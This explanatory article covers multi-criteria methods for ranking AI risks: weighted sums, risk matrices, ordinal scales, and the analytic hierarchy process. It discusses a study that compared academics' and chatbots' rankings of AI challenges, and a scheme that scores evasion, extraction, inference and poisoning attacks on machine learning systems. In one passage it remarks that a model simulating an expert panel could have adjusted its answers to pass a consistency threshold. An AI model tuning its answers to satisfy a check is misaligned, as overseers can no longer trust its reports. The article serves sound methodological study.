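# Multi-criteria methods for ranking AI risks from expert judgments

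## How scores on several criteria become a ranked list of risks

Multi-criteria methods are procedures for comparing things that differ in several respects. Governments use them to choose between road routes or nuclear waste sites, where a safer option may cost more or spoil a landscape. Analysts use them to rank the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by combining separate judgments about how bad a harm would be, how likely it is, how many people it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it.

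Organisations want ranked lists because there are so many AI risks. Peter Slattery's team reviewed 74 existing frameworks, found 1,725 documented risks and sorted most of them into 24 groups, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No company or regulator can give all 24 groups equal attention. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that unrealistic hopes of removing every risk lead organisations to waste scarce resources, and advises them to deal most urgently with the risks they judge highest.

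The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* traces the practical form of these methods to procedures that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976. Applying the methods to AI is new, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts multi-criteria analysis among the techniques whose suitability for decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) remains largely untested. Most of the general guidance is about choosing among options, where a high total means an attractive option. A risk ranking uses the same arithmetic, but a high total means a risk that deserves attention sooner.

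### The steps

To rank risks, someone lists them, chooses criteria for comparing them, scores each risk on each criterion, gives each criterion a numerical weight for how much it counts, combines the scores and weights into one total per risk, and sorts the risks by total. The British manual has eight stages because it adds a discussion of the decision's purpose at the start and a test at the end, in which the analyst varies the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changes.

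How broadly to define each risk is a judgment made before scoring, and it affects the ranking. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of it. Splitting an AI risk can also lower its rank. If an analyst divides "fraud" into voice-cloning scams, fake invoices and forged identity papers, each has less reach than fraud as a whole, and all three may end up further down the list.

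The scores go into a table with a row for each risk and a column for each criterion. Checking this table before choosing weights can settle some comparisons. If one risk scores at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on at least one, it dominates the other, and no set of positive weights can rank the dominated risk higher. Dominance seldom settles every comparison, and the methods differ mainly in what they do next. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), for example, derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time, while failure mode scoring multiplies three scores into a "risk priority number".

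### Five criteria and the direction of each

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Likelihood is the chance that it occurs, which means little unless the scorers agree on a time period. Breadth is how many people, sectors or places the harm would reach. A higher score on any of these three criteria raises a risk's priority.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, describes reversibility as the degree to which people affected by a harm could return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. The guide adds that the effort this takes differs between groups, and that marginalised people often have fewer resources to draw on. A high reversibility score should move a risk down the list of priorities rather than up, so assessors usually score irreversibility instead,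 or subtract the reversibility score from the top of the scale.

Researchers disagree about how much irreversibility should count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the main argument for counting it heavily, which is that after an existential catastrophe nobody can learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. Some researchers conclude that preventing very unlikely, very extreme events deserves priority alongside work on current harms, while others would balance the two differently.

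Tractability is how much effort spent on a risk would reduce it. 80,000 Hours calls this "solvability" and defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve if they doubled the direct effort now going into it. Whether tractability should affect the ranking depends on what the list is for. A funder deciding where the next million should go wants more tractable risks to rank higher. A regulator asking which risks are worst should leave tractability out, because a risk is no less severe when nobody knows how to reduce it. If a list mixes the two questions, readers can't tell whether a low-ranked risk is mild or is severe but hard to reduce.

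The criteria also overlap. The Council of Europe treats severity as a combination of scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, and for how long) and reversibility. Experts who score severity in that broad sense and then add separate scores for breadth and irreversibility count the same facts twice. Limiting severity to how serious the harm is for those affected avoids most of this double counting, provided the experts apply that narrower definition consistently.

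### Adding and multiplying

The commonest way to combine the scores is the weighted sum:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is a risk's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on for all n criteria. The weights usually sum to 1, so the total V stays on the same scale as the scores. Names for the formula include "linear additive model" and "simple additive weighting". Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, used a variant to rate how well an organisation protects its machine learning models. They left out pairwise comparisons because these would have required too many inputs from the evaluator.

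A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. People often want this, but it can produce odd results, and according to the British manual such trade-offs may be unacceptable where ethical issues are central. A partial remedy in the guidance is to set a limit on a criterion and separate out whatever falls beyond it before adding up the scores. For risks, that could mean keeping any risk above a certain severity on the urgent list, whatever its total score.

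The other common formula has only two terms:

risk = severity × likelihood

Multiplying likelihood by severity follows the ordinary definition of risk, which NIST gives as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. If likelihood is a true probability and severity is a quantity of harm, the product is the expected harm. For example, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is ten expected deaths.

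One more point of likelihood raises every risk's score by the same amount if the criteria are added, but raises a severe risk's score more than a mild one's if they are multiplied. Multiplying seems right here, since a rise in the chance of a catastrophe matters more than an equal rise in the chance of a nuisance. Adding is justified when people can judge a risk on one criterion without asking how it does on the others, a condition decision analysts call "mutual preference independence". According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the condition probably fails if people reply "it depends" when asked to trade one criterion against another. People seem bound to give that reply when the criteria are severity and likelihood.

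### An invented example

The four risks below are real concerns, but the scores are invented only to show the arithmetic. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score always means higher priority. The pathogen is one that someone makes with the help of AI. Loss of skills means that people forget how to do tasks they hand to AI systems.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Irreversibility | Breadth | Tractability |
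|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided pathogen | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Biased hiring software | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| AI-enabled fraud | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Loss of human skills | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

No risk in the table dominates another, so the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights of 0.2, the pathogen's total is 0.2 × (10 + 2 + 10 + 8 + 4) = 6.8, the highest of the four. The next table gives each risk's total under this and three other sets of weights, along with the product of its severity and likelihood. The weights in each set follow the same order of criteria.

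| Rule | Pathogen | Biased hiring | Fraud | Loss of skills | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights .2, .2, .2, .2, .2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | Pathogen |
| Weights .2, .5, .1, .1, .1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 | Fraud |
| Weights .2, .2, .1, .1, .4 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 | Biased hiring |
| Weights .1, .2, .2, .4, .1 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 | Loss of skills |
| Severity × likelihood | 20 | 36 | 50 | 42 | Fraud |

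Every risk comes first under some reasonable set of weights. A consumer protection agency that answers for harms happening this year might give half the weight to likelihood. A small foundation that wants to see results might give 0.4 to tractability. Someone who worries mostly about changes that affect a whole society would give the most weight to breadth. The pathogen ranks first when the scores are added with equal weights and last when they are multiplied, because its likelihood score of 2 lowers a sum of five terms only slightly but lowers a product a great deal.

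Equal weights favor whichever concern is divided into the most criteria, so they aren't a neutral choice. Severity, irreversibility and breadth all describe the size of the harm, so weighting the five criteria equally gives size 60% of the total and likelihood only 20%. Suppose a second analyst treats size, likelihood and tractability as three equal concerns, and splits the third given to size evenly among its three criteria. Biased hiring now leads with 7.1, fraud follows with 7.0, and the pathogen drops to last with 5.1. Both analysts can say that they weighted everything equally, but their rankings differ because the first counted size as three concerns and the second counted it as one.

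The weighted sum can also rank an impossible risk highly. If the pathogen's likelihood were 0, it would still score 6.4 under equal weights and tie with loss of skills for first place, whereas the product would be 0.

Clerical errors can also change the ranking, and nothing in the final list would reveal them. If the analyst forgets to invert the reversibility scores, and enters 0 for the pathogen, 6 for biased hiring, 7 for fraud and 2 for loss of skills, fraud ranks first under equal weights with 7.0 and the pathogen ranks last with 4.8.

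The invented scores favour instability, of course. The risks that do well on likelihood do badly on irreversibility, and the totals under equal weights all lie within 0.8 of each other. Where the same few risks score high on everything, the weights hardly matter, and only a test on the actual scores can tell which kind of case it is. But close totals also turn up in official guidance. A 2024 supplement to the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual on appraising public spending, works through a table of four options in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*. Option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, at the expense of two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. (An earlier table in the same document gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion, where the later ones have 80. With 40, A stays in front under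 both sets of weights. One entry matters as much here as the change of weights.)

### Ordinal scales

This arithmetic assumes that the scores behave like quantities, but often they do not. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order, so the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. School grades and finishing places in a race are the usual examples. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. He argues that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that doing so starts to seem plausible once someone replaces the words with arbitrary numbers.

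If severity in the example is ordinal, the pathogen's 10 means only that it is more severe than the other three risks. A 7 would mean the same, since the others score 6, 5 and 4. But with a 7 and equal weights, the pathogen's overall score falls from 6.8 to 6.2, and loss of skills moves into first place with 6.4, even though no expert has changed their judgment.

A ranking made by multiplying scores is even more sensitive to what each point stands for. Suppose that each extra point of severity means ten times as much harm, and that a likelihood of 2 means one chance in a thousand. The pathogen's expected harm is then 10¹⁰ × 0.001, or ten million units. Loss of skills would have an expected harm of at most one million units even if it were certain, and fraud and biased hiring come lower. The pathogen therefore moves from last place to first on the same scores. Severity and likelihood can each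 span many orders of magnitude, so this reading of the scale is no less reasonable than treating the points as evenly spaced. 80,000 Hours explicitly uses scales of this kind, on which two points mean a factor of ten. Adding those scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the grids that many organisations use to turn ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. He showed that such a grid can rate the smaller risk higher, and that it can lead to decisions worse than random ones when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would arguably rate the first "medium"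 and the second "high", although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. AI risks plausibly follow the pattern Cox warned about, ranging from frequent, milder harms such as fraud to rare, severe ones such as engineered pathogens.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the standard tests for unsafe model behaviour, found that scoring schemes rarely specify whether a difference in scores corresponds to a proportional change in risk. For example, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve people's exposure to harm. The review also tried a way to fix this in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. It took a clinical scale with levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 and asked experts how far apart the levels were. They placed the levels at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which makes the top level ten times as serious as level 1, rather than three times as the raw numbers imply. The experts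 may be wrong about these distances, but stating them explicitly lets others dispute them.

### What experts can know and what they value

Scores are judgments of fact, while weights are judgments of value. Whether somebody will cause an outbreak with an AI-aided pathogen in the next five years is a factual question, and although the answer is uncertain, evidence can bring people's estimates closer together. How much a permanent harm should count relative to a frequent one is a question of value. No experiment bears on it directly, and machine learning experts have no special authority to answer it.

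The Government Analysis Function's guide builds this division into its procedure. Subject experts judge how each option performs and should not express preferences in that role. A separate group, the "decision stakeholders", supplies the weights. One person may belong to both groups, but the two jobs should be kept separate. When a panel of AI specialists supplies both scores and weights, its ranking combines what the specialists know with what they care about, and a reader who sees only the final order cannot separate the two.

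Asking people how important each criterion is in general doesn't produce usable weights, because a criterion's weight should also depend on how much the options differ on it. The Green Book supplement gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is important, but it should have little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. In the recommended technique, swing weighting, people therefore judge whether moving from the worst level to the best on one criterion matters more than the same move on another. For AI risks, scorers can't usefully say whether severity is more important than likelihood until they have defined what 0 and 10 mean on each scale.

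The division is not perfectly clean, because values also affect the scores. A severity scale has to put different kinds of harm on the same level. The scale Saeri and colleagues used puts more than a million deaths on the same level as more than $100 billion of damage and the collapse of democracy worldwide, though they acknowledge that these may not be equivalent. 80,000 Hours similarly says that the exchange rates in its own scale, between extinction risk, income and years of healthy life, are very sensitive to people's worldviews and values. Experts who use such a scale accept its exchange rates, perhaps without noticing.

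Even so, the distinction helps identify what a disagreement is about. The consumer agency and a biosecurity funder could accept every score in the invented table and still disagree about which risk comes first, and further research on pathogens would do little to bring them together. Research might help if they disagree about the pathogen's likelihood. Raising that score from 2 to 7 would raise the pathogen's total under the agency's own weights from 5.2 to 7.7, just above fraud.

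## Pairwise comparison of six AI challenges by 38 academics and four chatbots

Most people can say which of two things matters more, and roughly by how much, but few can say offhand that severity deserves a weight of 0.35. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, calculates numerical weights from such comparisons. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), a study from the department of water management at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, applied the core of the method in nearly its simplest form. It asked 38 academics and four chatbots to compare six challenges that AI poses to society, two at a time, and computed a ranking from the answers.

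### Turning comparisons into weights

For each pair, the respondent picks a number from Saaty's scale. A 1 means the two items are equally important, 3 that one is slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for judgments in between. AHP treats these numbers as ratios, so if a respondent gives privacy a 5 over infrastructure, the method treats privacy as five times as important. The reverse comparison must then be 1/5, so respondents don't need to make it.

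An invented respondent compares three challenges and answers 3 for privacy over jobs, 5 for privacy over infrastructure, and 3 for jobs over infrastructure. Those three answers fill the whole matrix:

| | Privacy | Jobs | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Jobs | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the answers were perfectly consistent, every entry would be the ratio of two weights, and rescaling any column to sum to 1 would give those weights. These answers are inconsistent. The respondent rated privacy three times as important as jobs, and jobs three times as important as infrastructure, so privacy should be nine times as important as infrastructure, but the respondent said five. The first column therefore gives privacy a weight of 0.65, and the last gives 0.56.

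Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, resolved such conflicts with the principal eigenvector of the matrix. This is the set of weights w for which

A w = λmax w

where A is the matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue, a single number. In words, if you multiply each entry in a row by the weight of the item in that column and add up the results, you get the row's own weight times λmax. Software can find the eigenvector by squaring the matrix again and again, and rescaling the row sums each time, until they stop changing. With only three items there is an exact shortcut, which is to multiply the three entries in each row and take the cube root. That gives 2.466, 1 and 0.405, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.637 for privacy, 0.258 for jobs and 0.105 for infrastructure. (Saaty's own approximation, which is to rescale each column to sum to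 1 and then average across each row, gives 0.633, 0.260 and 0.106.)

For the privacy row, 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105 comes to 1.936, or about 3.04 times 0.637, so λmax is about 3.04. Saaty proved that λmax equals the number of items, n, when the answers are perfectly consistent and exceeds n otherwise. The excess gives the consistency index:

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

Here the index is about 0.019. AHP divides it by the random index, the average CI of matrices filled with random answers, to get the consistency ratio (CR). A table that Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) reproduce in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models for Transparent Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* gives a random index of 0.58 for three items and 1.24 for six. The example has three items, so its CR is 0.019 / 0.58, or about 0.03. The usual limit is 0.10, at which answers are a tenth as inconsistent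 as random ones.

That limit is a rule of thumb. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which uses AHP to weight the criteria for grading AI output, describes the ratio itself as a heuristic. If the invented respondent had answered 4 for privacy over infrastructure, the CR would have been 0.06. An answer of 3 would have raised it to 0.12, which is over the limit. The scale can also cause inconsistency because it stops at 9. If someone sincerely rates privacy 5 over jobs and jobs 5 over infrastructure, the consistent third answer is 25, but the highest available is 9, which gives a CR of 0.101. This matters for AI risks because some may differ in severity by factors of thousands.

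### The Novi Sad panel

The author first asked ChatGPT to name ten major challenges and then rank them by importance. The author then used those answers, published sources and conversations with academics to compile a final list of six. These are data privacy and security, economic disruption, ethical and moral considerations, resource and infrastructure limitations, social and cultural resistance, and regulation and governance.

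Six items make 15 pairs. If the respondent were perfectly consistent, five well-chosen comparisons would determine all six weights, so the other ten help average out errors and expose contradictions. The number of pairs for n items, n(n − 1)/2, grows quickly. Comparing all 24 groups of AI risk that Peter Slattery's team identified would take 276 judgments per person, so AHP studies tend to use short lists.

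The questionnaire went to 52 people on the author's email list, mostly academic colleagues from 15 countries in Europe and the United States. Their fields included engineering, economics, human sciences and telecommunications. All used the internet for work and had some familiarity with AI, but the author did not select them for expertise in AI risk. Eight did not answer or said they were not qualified, and 44 returned a completed matrix.

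The author excluded six of the 44 respondents because their consistency ratios (CRs) were far above the usual limit of 0.10. Of the remaining 38, 14 also had CRs above 0.10, two of them as high as 0.26. The author gives no cut-off that explains keeping these 14 and dropping the other six. Applying the 0.10 limit strictly would have excluded all 20 and left a panel of 24. The author calls the 38 respondents' average CR of 0.093 satisfactory, but an average below the limit doesn't mean that each respondent's answers were consistent.

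Failures on this scale are not unusual. Han and colleagues trained law students before having pairs of them weight criteria for legal questions, but still discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers as invalid or inconsistent.

The instructions may have contributed in Novi Sad. One worked example uses 5 for a challenge that is "strongly more important" than another, and the next uses 7 for the same phrase (entered as 1/7 because the less important challenge comes first). Two people with the same opinion could reasonably have entered different numbers.

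### Pooling the answers

An analyst can pool a group's judgments by averaging everyone's answers for each pair into one matrix and taking its eigenvector as the weights. The alternative is to pool priorities, which means working out each person's weights first and then averaging them.

AHP normally combines M people's numbers using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the Mth root. An ordinary average of judgments would break the rule that the two directions of a comparison are reciprocals. If one person answers 9 for privacy over jobs and another answers 1/9, the geometric mean is 1 in both directions. The ordinary mean is 4.56 in both directions, which would make each challenge more important than the other.

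The Novi Sad study pooled priorities, which keeps each person's consistency visible, whereas pooling judgments can hide contradictions. Suppose one respondent answers 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 3 for C over A, and another gives the exact opposite of all three. Both sets of answers are circular, with a CR of 1.15, slightly worse than random. Pooling their judgments produces a matrix that contains only 1s and has a CR of zero.

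Geometric means of weights also penalise items that divide a panel. If two people give a challenge 0.45 and 0.05, its geometric mean is 0.15, less than that of a challenge to which both give 0.20. An ordinary average would put the divisive challenge ahead, at 0.25. Using geometric means to rank risks therefore limits how far a strongly worried minority can move the result, even if nobody has discussed whether it should.

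### What came out

| Challenge | People: weight | People: rank | Chatbots: weight | Chatbots: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 0.259 | 1 | 0.445 | 1 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 0.226 | 2 | 0.110 | 3 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.171 | 3 | 0.050 | 6 |
| Economic disruption | 0.166 | 4 | 0.225 | 2 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 0.093 | 5 | 0.069 | 5 |
| Resource and infrastructure limitations | 0.085 | 6 | 0.101 | 4 |

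Social and cultural resistance ranked fifth of the six challenges for both the academics and the chatbots, although the abstract of *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* reports that both groups put it last. The academics put infrastructure limitations last, with a weight of 0.085 against 0.093 for social resistance. The chatbots put regulation and governance last, while the academics put it third. The abstract does not mention this disagreement, which is the most striking one between the two groups.

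Some of these positions are very fragile. The human weights are geometric means over 38 people, so the changes that would alter the order are easy to calculate. Regulation leads economic disruption by 0.171 to 0.166. The two would have swapped places if one respondent's own ratio of regulation to economic disruption had been lower by a factor of a little over three, which is the difference between "slightly more important" and "equal". Including any one of the six excluded questionnaires could therefore have changed which challenge came third. It would take three or four such changes to swap the bottom two challenges, about five to put ethics ahead of privacy, and nine or ten to bring regulation level with ethics. The grouping into two leading, two middling and two minor challenges is much more robust than the order within each pair.

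With only four chatbots, a smaller change in one respondent's answers can alter the ranking. If one chatbot changed its ratio between social resistance and regulation by a factor of 3.6, regulation would move out of last place. It would take a factor of more than 20 for regulation to draw level with ethics, which ranks third.

The chatbots' weights are also more spread out. Their top challenge has nine times the weight of their bottom one, compared with three times for the academics. Pooling strong but differing views brings the weights closer together, so the academics' narrower spread doesn't show that each of them considered the six challenges nearly equal.

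### What "importance" meant

Respondents compared the challenges directly for "importance", without separate criteria, so the author calls the procedure "AHP-inspired". In a full AHP, respondents compare the criteria with each other and then compare the items under each criterion, as in the next case, on attacks on machine learning systems. Here, one person might have rated economic disruption highly because it seemed certain to happen, and another because it would be hard to reverse. The resulting 0.166 mixes judgments of fact and value in unknown proportions.

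The items don't fit together very well either. Social resistance and infrastructure limitations are partly obstacles to the spread of AI, so someone who thinks AI is spreading too fast could welcome them. The description of ethical considerations includes bias and privacy, but privacy is also a separate challenge, so the top two places in the human ranking may partly reflect the same worry.

The consistency ratio (CR) can't make up for any of this either. The only respondent with a CR of exactly zero filled every cell with a 1, explaining that any aspect left unmanaged could build up into a critical threat, so all six were equally important. That view is defensible, but someone who just wanted to finish the form quickly could have produced the same matrix and the same perfect score. The weights don't help to tell such cases apart, since the respondent above whose comparisons were circular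 also ends up with equal weights, at a CR of 1.15.

Saaty wrote in 1977 that better consistency doesn't bring an answer closer to reality. It only shows that the judgments are closer to being logically related than to being random. The Novi Sad author draws a stronger conclusion, taking the small average distance between individual weights and the group's weights as confirming the "competency and quality" of the panel. But that distance measures agreement, and colleagues on one academic's email list may well agree for reasons other than being right.

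Asking respondents to review their conflicting answers seems better than repairing the answers by computer, since respondents can decide which one was wrong. According to *Doc2AHP* (2026), automated repair methods often prioritize getting the CR below 0.10 over preserving what the expert originally meant.

### The dispute over rank reversal

Because the study left out criteria, it avoided the longest-running argument about AHP. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of one item to a list can reverse the order of the others.

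In an invented example, severity and likelihood each have a weight of 0.5. An AI-aided pathogen is four times as severe as AI-enabled fraud, and fraud is five times as likely as the pathogen. AHP in its original form divides one point among the items under each criterion, so the pathogen gets 0.80 for severity and 0.17 for likelihood, and fraud gets 0.20 and 0.83. Fraud leads by 0.52 to 0.48. If a second type of fraud is added, exactly as severe and as likely as the first, the pathogen's shares become 0.67 and 0.09, for a total of 0.38, while each type of fraud gets 0.17 and 0.45, for a total of 0.31. The pathogen now leads, although no judgment about it or the first type of fraud has changed and all the comparisons are perfectly consistent.

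Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded from problems of this kind that AHP rankings are arbitrary. He blamed the assumption that people can set the weights of the criteria without considering the items being ranked. The effect of a weight depends on what else is on the list. In the example, a weight of 0.5 for likelihood adds 0.42 points to fraud's score when the list has two items, but only 0.23 when it has three.

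Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that ranks sometimes should reverse. In an example they borrow, a woman choosing between two hats slightly prefers the first. When the shop assistant finds another hat identical to the first, she may well buy the second, to avoid meeting somebody wearing the same hat. For cases where uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend the "ideal mode", in which the best item under each criterion scores 1 and the others score in proportion to it. Fraud then scores 0.625 and the pathogen 0.600, and adding a second type of fraud changes neither score. If an item added later beats the best item on some criterion, the analyst still scores it relative to the original best, so it gets more than 1.

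The hat argument has little force for ranking risks, because a risk doesn't become less dangerous when another one resembles it. The ideal mode, or another method with fixed scales, is therefore the right choice for a risk list. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes roughly this middle position, arguing that rank reversal doesn't invalidate AHP but that users must identify where it is suitable. Under the original form of AHP, adding one near-duplicate entry can reverse the order of risks already on the list, so a published ranking should state which mode it used.

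Even in a single matrix without criteria, the relative weights of two items can depend on what else is on the list. Saaty noted in his original paper that removing an item from an inconsistent matrix doesn't spread its weight proportionately over the rest. In his comparison of national wealth, the United States had about 3.5 times the weight of Japan when the Soviet Union was on the list and 2.7 times when it wasn't. The Novi Sad list could easily have had five challenges or seven, and an effect of that size would be more than enough to change the order of challenges with weights as close as 0.171 and 0.166.

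### Chatbots as panel members

The four chatbots in the Novi Sad study were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, which was still in development. They received the same empty matrix and explanation as the academics. Their average CR was 0.061, better than the human average, and only Gemini exceeded the limit, at 0.123. The author infers that AI systems may prioritise issues differently from humans and that governance should allow for this. Four sets of questionnaire answers seem weak evidence for how AI systems set priorities when they make decisions. ChatGPT had also helped to write the list of challenges it compared.

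Svoboda and Lande (2024) replaced the human panel altogether. In *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, they had GPT-4 play seven cybersecurity experts, each with an invented biography, who proposed and compared ways of protecting a data centre against social engineering (tricking staff into giving access). A later account of the experiment, *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025), reports a CR of 0.016 for the main criteria and ranks staff training first, with a weight of 0.277. It concludes that such agents can emulate expert judgment at much lower cost than a human panel.

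The low CR is weak evidence for that conclusion. It describes the pooled matrix, in which opposite errors cancel, and it would be just as low if the seven personas were consistently wrong. The personas also all run on the same model, so their agreement counts for much less than agreement among seven people with separate careers. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), ChatGPT 5 simulated an entire panel weighing ten criteria, and the prompt told the model to check that the ratio was below 0.10, so it could have adjusted its answers to meet that threshold.

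A better test compares a model's output with an external reference. Han and colleagues did this with legal questions that have known answers, and the results depended heavily on the model. Instructions to work through the AHP steps raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.3%, and an automatically assembled team of agents raised it to 81.7%. The same instructions lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 68.3% to 53.3%. When the researchers asked two models to re-rank the top ten universities in two published league tables, AHP moved each model's ranking closer to one table and further from the other. All the models were small and far behind the best of 2026, so stronger ones might well follow the procedure more reliably.

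Even a strong result on legal questions would not show that a model's weights are right, because there is no correct answer to check against for how much privacy should count against job losses. A model's weights can at most match those of some group of people. Researchers can test for a match if they specify the group and run the model many times, since *Doc2AHP* points out that a model's judgments contain a random element. The Novi Sad study reports one set of weights per chatbot, and the chatbots and the academics weighted regulation very differently.

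A more modest use of the model is to help people fill in the matrix. *Improving AHP consistency through cognitive collaboration with large language models* (2025) attributes much inconsistency to respondents who don't properly understand the task, and explores using AI tools to explain it and suggest revisions that respondents can accept or refuse. In Novi Sad, such a tool might have made some of the six discarded questionnaires usable, or at least let respondents clarify whether "strongly" meant 5 or 7.

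## Weighing attacks on machine learning systems with a hierarchy of criteria

The Novi Sad respondents compared whole challenges, and each could mean something different by "importance". In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), Bitton, Maman and colleagues instead asked experts to compare the properties that make an attack on a machine learning system serious. The team, from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and the Japanese company NEC, then scored each of two dozen types of attack by its properties, so no expert compared two attacks directly.

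The attacks fall into four broad kinds. Evasion means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it, as when a malicious file passes as harmless. Model extraction means copying a model, for instance by studying its answers to queries. Inference attacks reveal something about the data used to train a model, such as whether it includes a particular person's record. Poisoning means adding doctored examples to the training data.

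### Four branches and their weights

The hierarchy has four top-level categories. The "attacker model" covers the access and knowledge an attacker must have. Each of these divides into data and model, and then into single attributes, such as access to the model file or knowledge of the algorithm. The attributes of "impact" are tampering, denial of service and disclosure of information. "Complexity" depends on how the target builds and releases its models, and is highest when the owner first tries out each new model on a small share of live data. "Performance" covers how often the attack succeeds.

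Experts compare only items under the same parent in the hierarchy, so they make fewer comparisons. Bitton and colleagues publish weights for 24 attributes outside the performance branch. Weighting these attributes takes fewer than 100 comparisons with the hierarchy, well under half the number a flat list would require.

The weight of a single attribute (a "leaf") is the product of the weights down its branch. Access to the model file has the largest, at 0.144. Working backwards from the published figures, the attacker model has a weight of 0.497, access makes up 0.79 of that, and the model file makes up 0.366 of access:

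0.497 × 0.79 × 0.366 = 0.144

The last factor combines the choice between data and model with the choice of attribute. Each category's weight is the sum of the weights of its leaves. The figure for performance is 1 minus the other weights, assuming that all the weights sum to 1.

| Category | Attributes | Total weight | Heaviest attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | 17 | 0.497 | Access to the model file (0.144) |
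| Complexity | 4 | 0.238 | Trial on live data before release (0.095) |
| Impact | 3 | 0.171 | Disclosure of information (0.081) |
| Performance | not listed | 0.094 | not listed |

The attacker's requirements therefore carry almost three times as much weight as the attack's effects. The team calls the result a "severity score", following the standard system for rating flaws in ordinary software, but it mostly measures how hard an attack is to carry out rather than how bad the harm would be.

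### From weights to scores

The attacker model and complexity lower an attack's score because their weights measure difficulty, while impact and success rate raise it. The paper describes the final step only as a weighted average of the attributes that define the attack. A simplified version, which gives a fair idea of the method, starts from 0.497, subtracts the weight of everything the attacker needs, adds the weight of each kind of harm, and rescales the result so that the highest possible total, 0.668, becomes 10. The table compares an evasion attack that uses only a model's final decisions with a poisoning attack that requires write access to the training data but no inside knowledge of the model.

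| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| What the attacker needs | −0.022 | −0.130 |
| Harm caused | +0.066 | +0.090 |
| Total | 0.541 | 0.457 |
| Rescaled to 10 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Published score | 7.9 | 6.8 |

This version leaves out complexity and performance and fits some other attacks less well, so it isn't the team's exact formula. But it shows where the gap comes from, as poisoning gains 0.024 for also causing denial of service and loses 0.108 for needing more access and knowledge.

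The full ranking follows the same pattern. Model extraction by queries scores highest, at 8.0, and the evasion attack in the table comes second. The eight varieties of poisoning score between 5.6 and 6.8, which Bitton and colleagues attribute to the need to write to the training set. Their text also places a second evasion technique, in which the attacker practises on a substitute model, among the three most severe attacks. In their table, however, it scores only 7.1, behind several inference attacks, while a version that requires more knowledge of the training data scores 7.6. Someone may have swapped the two rows, though even 7.6 would not be enough for third place.

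The impact branch records the kind of harm but not its extent. A single misclassified file counts as tampering, as does a corrupted model that misclassifies such files for every customer until somebody retrains it. An assessor who cared about extent would want to add an attribute for it, which would probably raise the score of poisoning attacks.

### Eight experts and their agreement

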